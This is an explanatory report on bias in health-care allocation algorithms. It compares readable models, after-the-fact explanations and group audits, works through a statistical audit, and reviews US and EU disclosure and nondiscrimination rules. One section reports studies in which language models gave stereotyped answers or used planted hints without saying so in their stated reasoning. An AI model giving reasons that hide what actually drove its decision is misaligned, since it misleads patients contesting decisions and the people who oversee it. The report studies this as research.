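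An investigator with access to an algorithm can rerun it with one input changed. They can also check records for what the developers chose to predict, which inputs they allowed and which past cases they used. Kleinberg and colleagues consider these choices the main way that human bias enters an algorithm.

Several of the health care cases support them. In a test, changing the outcome that the cost-predicting score was trained to predict removed most of its bias, and there is no comparable way to correct thousands of doctors at once. If doctors had judged kidney function by eye instead of by formula, nobody could have worked out how much waiting time to give back to each patient. The unequal death rates before the UK's liver score also suggest that the older arrangements were not necessarily fairer.

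Bias in human decisions can also be measured to some extent, though. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a single method for detecting unjustified disparities in both kinds of decision, such as when members of one group do better than similarly qualified members of another. A hospital with good data on need could use this method to check whether its doctors favor one group. With an algorithm, the hospital can also trace the disparity to a particular design choice and test a correction before using it on patients.

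Kleinberg and colleagues make all this conditional on developers storing every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and making it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Few of the rules in the table met this condition while they were doing harm. In Idaho, it took a lawsuit to get the records and the analyst's testimony.

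To find bias, someone needs a reason to compare groups as well as access to the data, the label and the results. Optum had that access, but outside researchers made the comparison that exposed the bias.

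## Explaining a model and auditing its results

A hospital that wants to know whether a score is fair can ask the developer for a model simple enough to read, such as a formula with a few weights. If the model is too complex to read, the developer can run separate software that estimates which inputs raised or lowered a patient's score. The developer or the hospital can also audit the results by comparing each group's scores with an independent measure of need, which exposes different biases than explaining the model does.

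### What each would have exposed

If Optum had attached an explanation to every cost-predicting score, a typical one might have listed high spending last year, two hospital stays and kidney disease. Those are sensible reasons to offer someone a nurse's help, and they would have reassured most doctors. A list of the model's inputs would have been no more useful, because insurance claims can be used to predict either illness or cost. Buyers would have known what to check if Optum had stated in one line that the model's label, the outcome it was trained to predict, was cost.

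| Case | Reading the rule | Explaining single results | Auditing results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-predicting score | Only if the rule came with its label | Unlikely, since the reasons look sensible | Yes, against illness |
| Race term in kidney equations | Yes, it is one multiplication | Yes, if the report showed the result with and without it | Yes, against directly measured kidney function |
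| UK liver score, cancer patients | No, the fault lay in how two separate models compared | Yes, by adding cancer to a patient's details | Yes, by tracking who got offers |
| UK liver score, younger adults | Partly, since the five-year cap was a clue | Partly, by changing the age | Yes |
| Arkansas home-care hours | Yes, with the software's code | Yes, if changing the diagnosis left the hours the same | Yes, by diagnosis |
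| Idaho home-care budgets | No, the dollar amounts looked ordinary | No | Yes, with a separate measure of need |

An audit could have caught every fault in the table, but it requires records on many people and may reveal a gap without revealing its cause. Reading the Arkansas code would have directly revealed the faulty step. Changing one input to see how the result changes, as Harrison's liver calculator allows, requires neither the code nor a large dataset.

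### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can understand from the start. An after-the-fact explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, people could use it instead of the black box, so it has to be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

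A simple model that closely imitates an opaque one can still give the wrong reasons for its results. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

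Rudin argues that complex models are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones on data made up of meaningful facts, which describes much of a medical record. Many people accept black boxes because they assume otherwise. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the accuracy of different methods on the same data differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models and correcting the data errors this revealed. In one Florida county, three rules using age, sex and past offenses predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

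A long list of inputs also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Idaho ran the same risk because its assessment points were copied by hand.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Hospitals could then decide whether the complexity is worthwhile, and sellers would have to try readable methods.

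Readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, as Rudin acknowledges, and "readable" is harder to define for images than for tables. The claim about accuracy also has to be tested task by task, and the heart-transplant comparisons described earlier gave mixed results. A readable rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it critically. Published kidney equations included the race term for two decades. A cost model with only five weights would also still predict cost rather than health need.

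### The case for testing instead

The opposing argument is that evidence that a model works is worth more than an explanation of why, so a model should have to pass the same kind of test as a drug. Doctors often do not know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast and surrounding tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from coming back, until trials showed that they were wrong.

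Choosing a readable model over a more accurate black box can lead to deaths. If the black box finds 85 of every 100 cancers and the readable model finds 80, choosing the readable one leaves five more people undiagnosed. Rudin replies that the gap usually disappears with enough work. Much of this dispute is therefore factual, and developers could settle it for each task by building both models and comparing their accuracy.

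Accuracy on past records does not guarantee better care. A doctor who can't see which factors a model used may count a symptom twice or ignore a good recommendation. A slightly less accurate model that doctors use well could help patients more.

Supporters of readable models and supporters of testing both cite a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Supporters of readable models point out that a doctor who sees a negative weight on asthma can remove it. Supporters of testing answer that the model was right about deaths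 under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

The asthma example is a reason to use models that people can read when allocating care. A simple audit could have missed the problem, because patients with asthma did die less often, as the model predicted. An auditor would have had to ask how sick these patients were before treatment.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's doubts about after-the-fact explanations but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They want rigorous testing, both on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a condition for clinical use. According to *Beware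 explanations from AI in health care*, many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are black boxes, so a rule requiring explanations now would mostly produce after-the-fact ones.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how it behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unexplained models that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

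Testing is a stronger safeguard than explanation for scores that allocate care, provided that the test measures need. The cost-predicting score would have passed "rigorous validation" if no one had specified what to validate it against.

### An experiment with a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let doctors catch a faulty model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

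Clinicians in one study diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on most.

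| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Among people who saw the biased model, those who also saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done nothing, or they may have recovered up to about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, but they did not make the biased model safe. When the model was really judging age, the heat map clearly highlighted bone instead of lung, and some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

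The participants were answering a survey and saw each kind of model only three times, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved. Heat maps are also only one kind of explanation, and not a very good one. Rudin shows an image classifier whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same, because a map shows which parts of the image the model used but not how it used them. Software that draws such maps on X-rays was consistently worse than radiologists at marking disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

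Other trials of explanations are mostly weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

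None of these experiments tested a score that allocates care, but the flaw in the cost-predicting score would probably have been harder to detect than the flaw in the model whose explanations highlighted bone, because explanations of the score would have pointed to real illnesses and hospital stays.

### Language models and the reasons they give

A language model can write a fluent explanation for every decision, which makes it attractive for sorting emergency patients or reviewing requests for coverage. Researchers can also easily test whether its recommendation changes when they present the same case several times and change only the patient's stated race or income.

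Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues tested nine models in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They used 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, each in 32 versions with identical medical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. Patients described as high-income got significantly more recommendations for advanced scans such as CT and MRI, while those described as low- or middle-income were often recommended basic tests or none.

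Some of the differences meant more care. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black or homeless. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was medically warranted. Unneeded procedures are also harmful, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed part of the problem. The study did not cover insurers' coverage decisions. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

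A model's stated reasons are unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. Suppose a model reviews 100 requests for a scan twice, once with each patient described as rich and once as poor. It approves 60 of the first set and 50 of the second. For each refusal, it writes that the symptoms are mild and the examination was normal. That may be true of every patient it refused, so a reviewer who reads the refusals one by one finds nothing wrong. Only comparing the two sets shows that describing the same patients as poor led to ten fewer approvals.

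In experiments outside medicine, language models have explained their answers without mentioning what actually influenced them. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models gave answers in line with social stereotypes and then justified them on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested newer models, which write out their reasoning before answering, by putting hints about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A patient who appeals a refusal of care may therefore be contesting a reason that had little to do with the decision.

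A hospital can run the swapping test without access to a model's workings, but the test covers only what the researcher swaps. A patient's address, insurance or first language can carry the same information as a stated race, so swapping only the race can miss bias. The test also can't detect bias that comes from records with too little information, because every version of the case has the same record.

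### How to audit a score

Before an audit, a hospital has to find out which risk scores it uses. This can be difficult because staff often don't think of these scores as algorithms. The *Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues suggests talking to people across the organization, searching the records system for column names containing words like "risk," "index" or "predict," and putting one senior person in charge of the list. The hospital then audits each score in six steps.

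1. **Name the ideal label.** The auditor asks what decision the score supports and what it would predict if the data were perfect. For an extra-care program, that might be how sick each patient will be next year. Patients should help to answer this. The clinicians and patients who worked with Chakradeo and colleagues noted that scores for bowel disease in children came from clinician researchers alone, and that even patients in the "mild" category often suffer from fatigue, which clinicians tend to ignore.
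2. **Name the actual label.** This is a specific variable in a specific dataset, such as total insurance payments over twelve months. "Risk" is not an answer. Software cannot do this step, because no automatic check can tell that a model is predicting the wrong thing accurately.
3. **Choose independent measures of health.** They should come from a source that doesn't depend on the actual label. For a cost score, blood tests, blood pressure and diagnoses are better than past spending.
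4. **Compare groups at equal score.** If patients in one group are sicker than patients in another with the same score, the score is probably biased. To rule out noise, the auditor should also compare the scores of equally sick patients.
5. **Simulate a change.** The auditor retrains the model on a better label, or moves the threshold, and counts who would gain and lose places. In the 2019 study, changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked group. If no change helps, the *Playbook* advises suspending the score.
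6. **Repeat the audit after deployment.** Patients, treatments and billing habits change. Gadhoumi and colleagues describe a sequence that Duke Health, a North Carolina hospital system, uses for new models. The model first runs silently on live data without alerting anyone, then a small group of staff tries it, and only then does the whole system get it, with regular checks.

The auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. Chin and colleagues ask health systems, vendors and researchers to routinely compare outcomes by income as well as by race and ethnicity. Comparing by income can reveal problems that an audit by race alone would miss. Chakradeo and colleagues cite Dutch analyses in which a European heart-risk score performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status, as well as for people of non-Dutch origin.

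### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a hospital enrolls patients who score above the 97th percentile. An auditor looks at a narrow band of scores just below that cutoff. The band contains 400 patients from group A, who average 3.6 chronic conditions, and 60 from group B, who average 4.4. The standard deviation in both groups is 2.0.

The gap is 0.8 conditions. To see whether chance could explain it, the auditor calculates the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of patients to another:

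standard error = √(2.0² ÷ 400 + 2.0² ÷ 60) ≈ 0.28

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.3 to 1.3. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and group B's patients are probably sicker at the same score.

A smaller hospital might have the same 400 patients from group A but only 10 from group B. The standard error is then 0.64, and the interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.1, so the hospital cannot rule out that there is no gap or that the gap favors group B. If the true gap were 0.8, an audit of this size would detect it only about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 56 patients from group B in the band. Six small hospitals with ten each could reach that number by pooling their data, as long as they use the same score and count conditions in the same way.

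Next, the auditor compares the scores of equally sick patients across groups. Suppose that among patients with exactly four conditions, group A's average score is at the 90th percentile and group B's is at the 84th. Noise alone would not rank equally sick people differently by group, so this gap points to a problem with the label or the inputs.

The auditor can also estimate how many patients the gap keeps out of the program. Suppose the average number of conditions rises by 0.2 with each percentile near the cutoff. A gap of 0.8 conditions then corresponds to four percentiles, so group B's patients at the 93rd percentile are about as sick as group A's at the 97th. If the hospital has 2,000 patients from group B, spread evenly over the percentiles, about 80 of them fall between those two points. They don't qualify, though on average they are at least as sick as the group A patients who barely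 qualify.

A lower cutoff for group B would let those 80 in, but it would treat patients differently by group and leave the wrong label in place for everyone. Retraining the model on a health label addresses the cause, and the retrained score would need its own audit.

### What hospitals check

In 2024, 56.9% of US hospitals with machine learning said they checked all or most of their models for bias. That figure is self-reported, and a check for bias can mean many things. Gadhoumi and colleagues grouped 35 studies of bias reduction by fairness measure. Sixteen compared some version of accuracy across groups, nine compared how often the model selected each group, and eight looked at calibration. A score that predicts cost could pass the accuracy and calibration checks if the hospital compared its predictions with actual costs. The share of hospitals whose checks would have caught the cost-predicting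 score is therefore probably well below 56.9%, though nobody has measured it.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as success in reducing bias. None of the 35 studies reported asking patients or anyone else affected how large a reduction would matter to them.

### What gets in the way

Auditing results by race requires data on each patient's race. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital whose patients had reported their own race, but they counted everyone who identified as Black in one group, so they could not show whether people who were both Black and Hispanic fared differently from other Black patients. Many insurers lack self-reported data for many of their members and use software to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

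When software guesses which group patients belong to, its mistakes usually make a bias look smaller. In the worked audit, suppose that a fifth of the patients the software puts in group B really belong to group A, and that 3% of those it puts in group A really belong to group B. If these mistakes are unrelated to how sick people are, the measured gap shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.6. With 60 patients in group B, the interval then barely excludes zero, so the evidence for a real bias looks weak.

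An audit can miss bias in a score if its measure of health has the same bias. If doctors record every condition in group A but only 80% of those in group B, patients in group B who have 4.5 conditions look as healthy as patients in group A who have 3.6, and the audit shows no gap between them. Coots and colleagues avoided this problem in their diabetes example by using a national survey that included a blood test, so people with undiagnosed diabetes still counted as ill. Few hospitals can test everyone, but an auditor can at least look for measures that depend less on access to a doctor.

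Death rates can also mislead an audit. Coots and colleagues discuss an American Heart Association score for hospital patients with heart failure, which predicted a lower risk of dying for Black patients because fewer of them had died in the data. One possible reason is that patients who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted to the cardiology ward, and fewer Black patients had seen one. Those who were admitted may have been healthier and had better access to care than Black patients with heart failure in general. An audit on similar patients would confirm the score, but the score could underestimate risk at a hospital that serves many people without regular care.

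A vendor's contract can also make a score hard to explain or audit. A hospital that buys a score may get only the final number, and its contract may forbid it to share results with others. The ban on sharing hurts small hospitals most, because a hospital with only ten patients from group B can learn almost nothing about how well the score works for that group without combining its results with other hospitals'.

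## Who must disclose what, and to whom

A hospital that buys a score can ask the vendor what the score predicts, how it treats different groups and whether the hospital may share its findings, but the vendor can refuse. Patients have no contract with the vendor, so what they learn depends on the law and on the goodwill of whoever uses the score.

Information alone may not do much good for the people a rule affects. Transparency makes information about the rule available, while accountability means that someone has to answer for its results and that other people can make them change it. The race term in kidney equations was in medical journals for two decades, but nobody had to justify its effect on the transplant list. At Stanford, residents got an apology and vaccinations within days, even though the hospital had not explained its formula.

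The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy memo on Medicaid, notes that existing accountability rules assume someone can explain a decision, question it, appeal it and trace it to a responsible person. Civil rights enforcement also relies mostly on individual complaints, but an algorithm's bias shows up in statistics that no single patient has.

### A test for fair limits on care

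The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test of accountability in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), which dealt with insurers that refuse to cover treatments. They started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about who should get scarce care. For example, people disagree about whether a liver should go to the sickest patient or to the one who would gain the most years of life, and no shared principle settles the question. Daniels and Sabin argued that a limit on care can still be legitimate if the process behind it meets four conditions.

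| Condition | What it requires | How the UK liver score did |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the limit and the reasons for it | The formula was public, but the stated reason, benefit from a transplant, did not match a ranking that mostly reflected how soon a patient would die without one |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting everyone's needs with limited resources | Urgency and benefit both pass; the reason for the five-year cap, that the data were at hand, has nothing to do with who should get a liver |
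| Appeal and revision | People can dispute a decision, and the rule changes when better evidence or arguments appear | Sarah Meredith had nowhere to appeal, and the cap has outlasted the warning a patient group gave in 2015 |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold | NHS Blood and Transplant both ran the scheme and reviewed it, and no outside body seems to have made it answer the 2015 warning |

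People can use this test to criticize the liver score without first deciding whether urgency or years of life matters more, which is its main attraction. Its weak point is the word "fair-minded," since both sides of the liver dispute would call themselves that. In practice, the relevance condition is better at ruling out reasons of convenience than at choosing between two serious reasons.

The test also covers reasons and procedures, both of which can be good even when the rule is biased. Suppose a health system announces that its nurses will phone the sickest patients, ranks patients by predicted cost, and hears every appeal. It could meet all four conditions on paper and still enroll too few Black patients, because people who never got a call wouldn't know they had something to appeal. Someone also has to compare the results across groups.

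### What each audience needs

| Audience | What they need | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A specific reason for the decision, and a route of appeal to someone who can change it | Correct a wrong fact, or show why the rule doesn't fit their case |
| Clinicians | The label, and the situations in which the score is unreliable | Overrule the score when it misses what they can see |
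| Hospitals and insurers that buy a score | Results for each group, measured against need | Refuse to buy it, or demand a better label |
| Regulators and researchers | Patient-level scores, with an independent measure of need | Find a bias that no hospital or patient could detect alone |

Patients, doctors and purchasing committees need different disclosures because they have different amounts of time and power. A patient has nothing to dispute when the only reason given for a denial is "does not meet medical necessity," as in the imaginary case that opens the Federation of American Scientists' memo. A doctor with ten minutes per patient needs two lines, such as "predicts next year's cost, not illness." Results by group would be useless to that doctor during an appointment, but a purchasing committee could use them to reject a product.

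The table leaves out source code because few of these readers could use it. Source code matters most when the error is in the programming, as it was in Arkansas.

### A US disclosure rule with three weeks left

A US federal rule that came close to serving the third audience ends this month. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic record software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

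Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to make 31 facts available to users about any predictive tool supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, lists them by type: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, its test performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule applied to tools supplied by the software's developer, so it might not cover a score that a hospital bought separately from another firm.

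On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5 that drops both requirements, effective December 28. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer face federal checks on whether they watch for declining accuracy. The text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), presents the cuts as a way to reduce burdens on developers and promote innovation. The estimated $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, so dropping these disclosures saves less than that.

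ONC explained its reasons most fully in its proposal in the Federal Register (2025). It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one of these entries, and it knew of no case in which the disclosures had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. In 2024 the agency had forecast that the disclosures would save up to $3 billion over ten years by steering hospitals to better sepsis models, but it now said that such benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that the rule covered them but not the many other companies selling medical AI.

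This is thin evidence for repeal. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and ONC based its claim that clinicians lack time to read the entries on an April 2025 letter from the trade association of the health record companies, which pay for compliance. A hospital committee that reads the entries before buying a product has no reason to publish that fact, so one would expect a lack of public evidence even if committees used them.

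Nobody has produced good evidence that the rule worked, either. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some argued that the people who actually read the disclosures were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety staff. That is plausible, and the rule may have put the information in front of the wrong people. The developers' complaint about unequal treatment is also fair, but it supports a wider rule at least as well as it supports having no rule. ONC acknowledged that it lacks the authority to write a wider rule.

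From December 28, a hospital that wants these facts will have to require them in its purchase contract. A large hospital system can insist on this, but a small hospital that relies on one supplier for all its records probably can't.

### The duty not to discriminate

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210. HHS issued that rule in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to health programs that receive HHS money, including nearly every hospital.

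Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that a "patient care decision support tool" under this rule can be software or a paper flowchart, and can include tools used to decide eligibility for care or medical necessity. The kidney equations would count, but a formula that divides money among hospitals probably would not, because the rule covers only tools connected with clinical decisions.

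Since May 1, 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools.

Searching by input easily finds the race term in the kidney equations, but it works less well for a bad label. The commercial score in the 2019 study left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it. The search would not have shown that the problem was the use of cost as the label. A score built only on past spending would not be on the list, though the general ban on discriminating through such tools would still cover it.

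The rule, 92.210, remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that HHS will not enforce those parts. It is less certain whether HHS will enforce 92.210. By spring 2025 the American College of Radiology was telling its members that the department's intentions had become less clear after HHS reorganized and removed guidance from its website.

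HHS has meanwhile withdrawn from a broader kind of enforcement. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. For decades, HHS regulations applied this ban to rules with an unjustified unequal effect, known as disparate impact, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department cited that policy in its own Title VI rule in the Federal Register (2025). HHS (2026) announced on July 23 that it was also removing disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The change took effect immediately, without prior public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

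Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, patients can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which leaves unintended effects to federal agencies. In almost all the documented health care cases, the bias was unintended. A hospital that uses a cost-predicting score, with no race input and no intent to harm anyone, is no longer at risk under HHS's Title VI rules, even if patients of one race are much sicker than those of another at the score's threshold.

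The administration argues that liability for unequal effects is unconstitutional because it pushes institutions to decide by race. The worry has some basis in lung cancer screening, which selects different shares of each racial group for good medical reasons. A hospital that feared a lawsuit might equalize the shares and harm patients. But disparate-impact law allowed a rule with unequal results if the institution showed that the rule met a legitimate need and that no less harmful rule would. The liver and lung rules might pass this test, though the cost-predicting score would be hard to defend, because a model trained to predict something other than cost served sick patients better.

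State law may still reach unintended effects, as New York's regulators claimed when they wrote to UnitedHealth in 2019.

### Insurers' decisions

Medicare's rules for private insurers come closer to giving patients a reason for a coverage decision and a person responsible for it. According to The Regulatory Review, an April 2023 rule lets Medicare Advantage insurers use an algorithm for a coverage decision only if they consider the individual patient's situation, have a qualified clinician review the decision, and publish their internal criteria. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators added that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for nursing-home care.

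Another rule that month set deadlines for prior authorization and required a specific reason for each refusal. Insurers must also publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and reversals on appeal. The totals combine all patients, so they cannot show whether poor or Black patients get more refusals. The rule does not cover prescription drugs or most employer plans.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, extends similar protections to health plans that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. An algorithm must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, may not rely solely on data about groups, and must be open to inspection by the state. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed laws with the same general aim. None of these laws applies to plans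 that large employers fund themselves, because federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules.

All of them depend on the human reviewer. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor whose argument The Regulatory Review describes, asks how much independence the reviewer must have to overrule the software, which the 2023 rule does not specify. Review can change many decisions. In Texas, the AI in Medicare's WISeR pilot approved 62% of requests, and clinicians raised the figure to 84%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained. But a doctor who signs refusals in batches, as plaintiffs allege happened at Cigna, would also formally count as a human reviewer.

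### Why device review seldom applies

The FDA reviews software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Many allocation tools fall outside that definition because they concern the provision and administration of care, as Jenna Becker explained in *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech* (2021). Congress made much of this explicit in 2016 by excluding administrative software from the definition, including software that analyzes past claims to predict future use of care, determines eligibility for benefits or manages the health of populations. A score like Optum's closely matches these excluded uses.

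Becker notes that vendors of these tools had no duty to tell regulators or buyers how they developed them. Oliva proposes that the FDA classify software that controls access to treatment as a medical device, or that Congress amend the law to do so. Insurers' tools would then need a safety review before use and monitoring afterwards.

FDA device review would help only if reviewers evaluated how hospitals actually use a product. The agency judges a product against its intended use. A score sold as a predictor of cost would probably have passed that test because it predicts cost well.

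### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. AI is high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for health care and other essential services, or to reduce or withdraw those services. It is also high-risk when used to set prices or assess risks for individual health insurance, or to sort emergency calls or emergency patients, as is AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

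Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before they use it. A person harmed by a decision based on a listed use can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

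The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

The Act also leaves out many simple formulas, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes rules written solely by people. It would not cover Stanford's vaccine ranking, and it might not cover a points table for home-care hours, although such a table can do as much harm as a trained model.

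An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that are fully automated and have serious effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation, but that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be. Harrison's calculator does this for liver patients. The ruling would help a patient whose care depends on an automated score, but it may not help one whose doctor made a real decision after seeing the score.

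### Objections to disclosure

Companies say that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Oliva points out that this claim keeps outside experts from testing coverage algorithms. A company that has spent years collecting data and tuning a model would lose something if competitors got the weights. But competitors couldn't rebuild the product from the label and the results by group, which are the facts that matter most for bias. UnitedHealth has publicly said that Optum's score was designed to predict cost, and Epic tells its customers how it developed its second sepsis model. When a dispute requires secret material, a judge can order everyone to keep it confidential, as the court in Idaho proposed. The EU court similarly ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the claim.

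Providers can also exploit a rule they understand, as some transplant doctors have done. US liver priority once depended partly on whether a patient was in intensive care, and federal prosecutors accused three Chicago hospitals of putting patients there to move them up the list. The University of Illinois paid $2 million in 2003 to settle the claim. The MELD score, which uses blood tests instead of the patient's location, removed this incentive. But in 2012, investigators in Germany found that doctors had reported false data, including dialysis that never took place, to raise their patients' MELD scores.

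The formula shows why dialysis was worth inventing. MELD treats a patient on dialysis as having a creatinine of 4.0. For the patient in the earlier example, whose real value was 2.0, a false report adds

9.57 × ln(4.0 ÷ 2.0) ≈ 6.6 points

and raises the score from about 22 to 28. Hiding the formula would hardly have prevented this, because transplant doctors have to know which facts to send in and soon learn which ones count. Germany introduced regular inspections of transplant centers and made falsifying the data a crime.

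Publishing results can also have side effects. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons operated on healthier patients and sicker patients did worse. A hospital that had to publish how sick its enrolled patients are on average, by race, might be tempted to record more diagnoses for one group. An auditor can limit this by using blood tests or other measures that are harder to inflate.

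Disclosure can work even if most people never read the documents, because one capable reader can be enough. Most users of the deprivation index never looked at how it was built. A few researchers recomputed it and published their papers in 2023, and Medicare changed how it used the index for 2024, though there may have been other reasons for the change. Publication seems to have helped in such cases because the reader could test the results and had someone to put pressure on. Publication does not always help, however, even when there are thousands of expert readers, as there were for the kidney equations.

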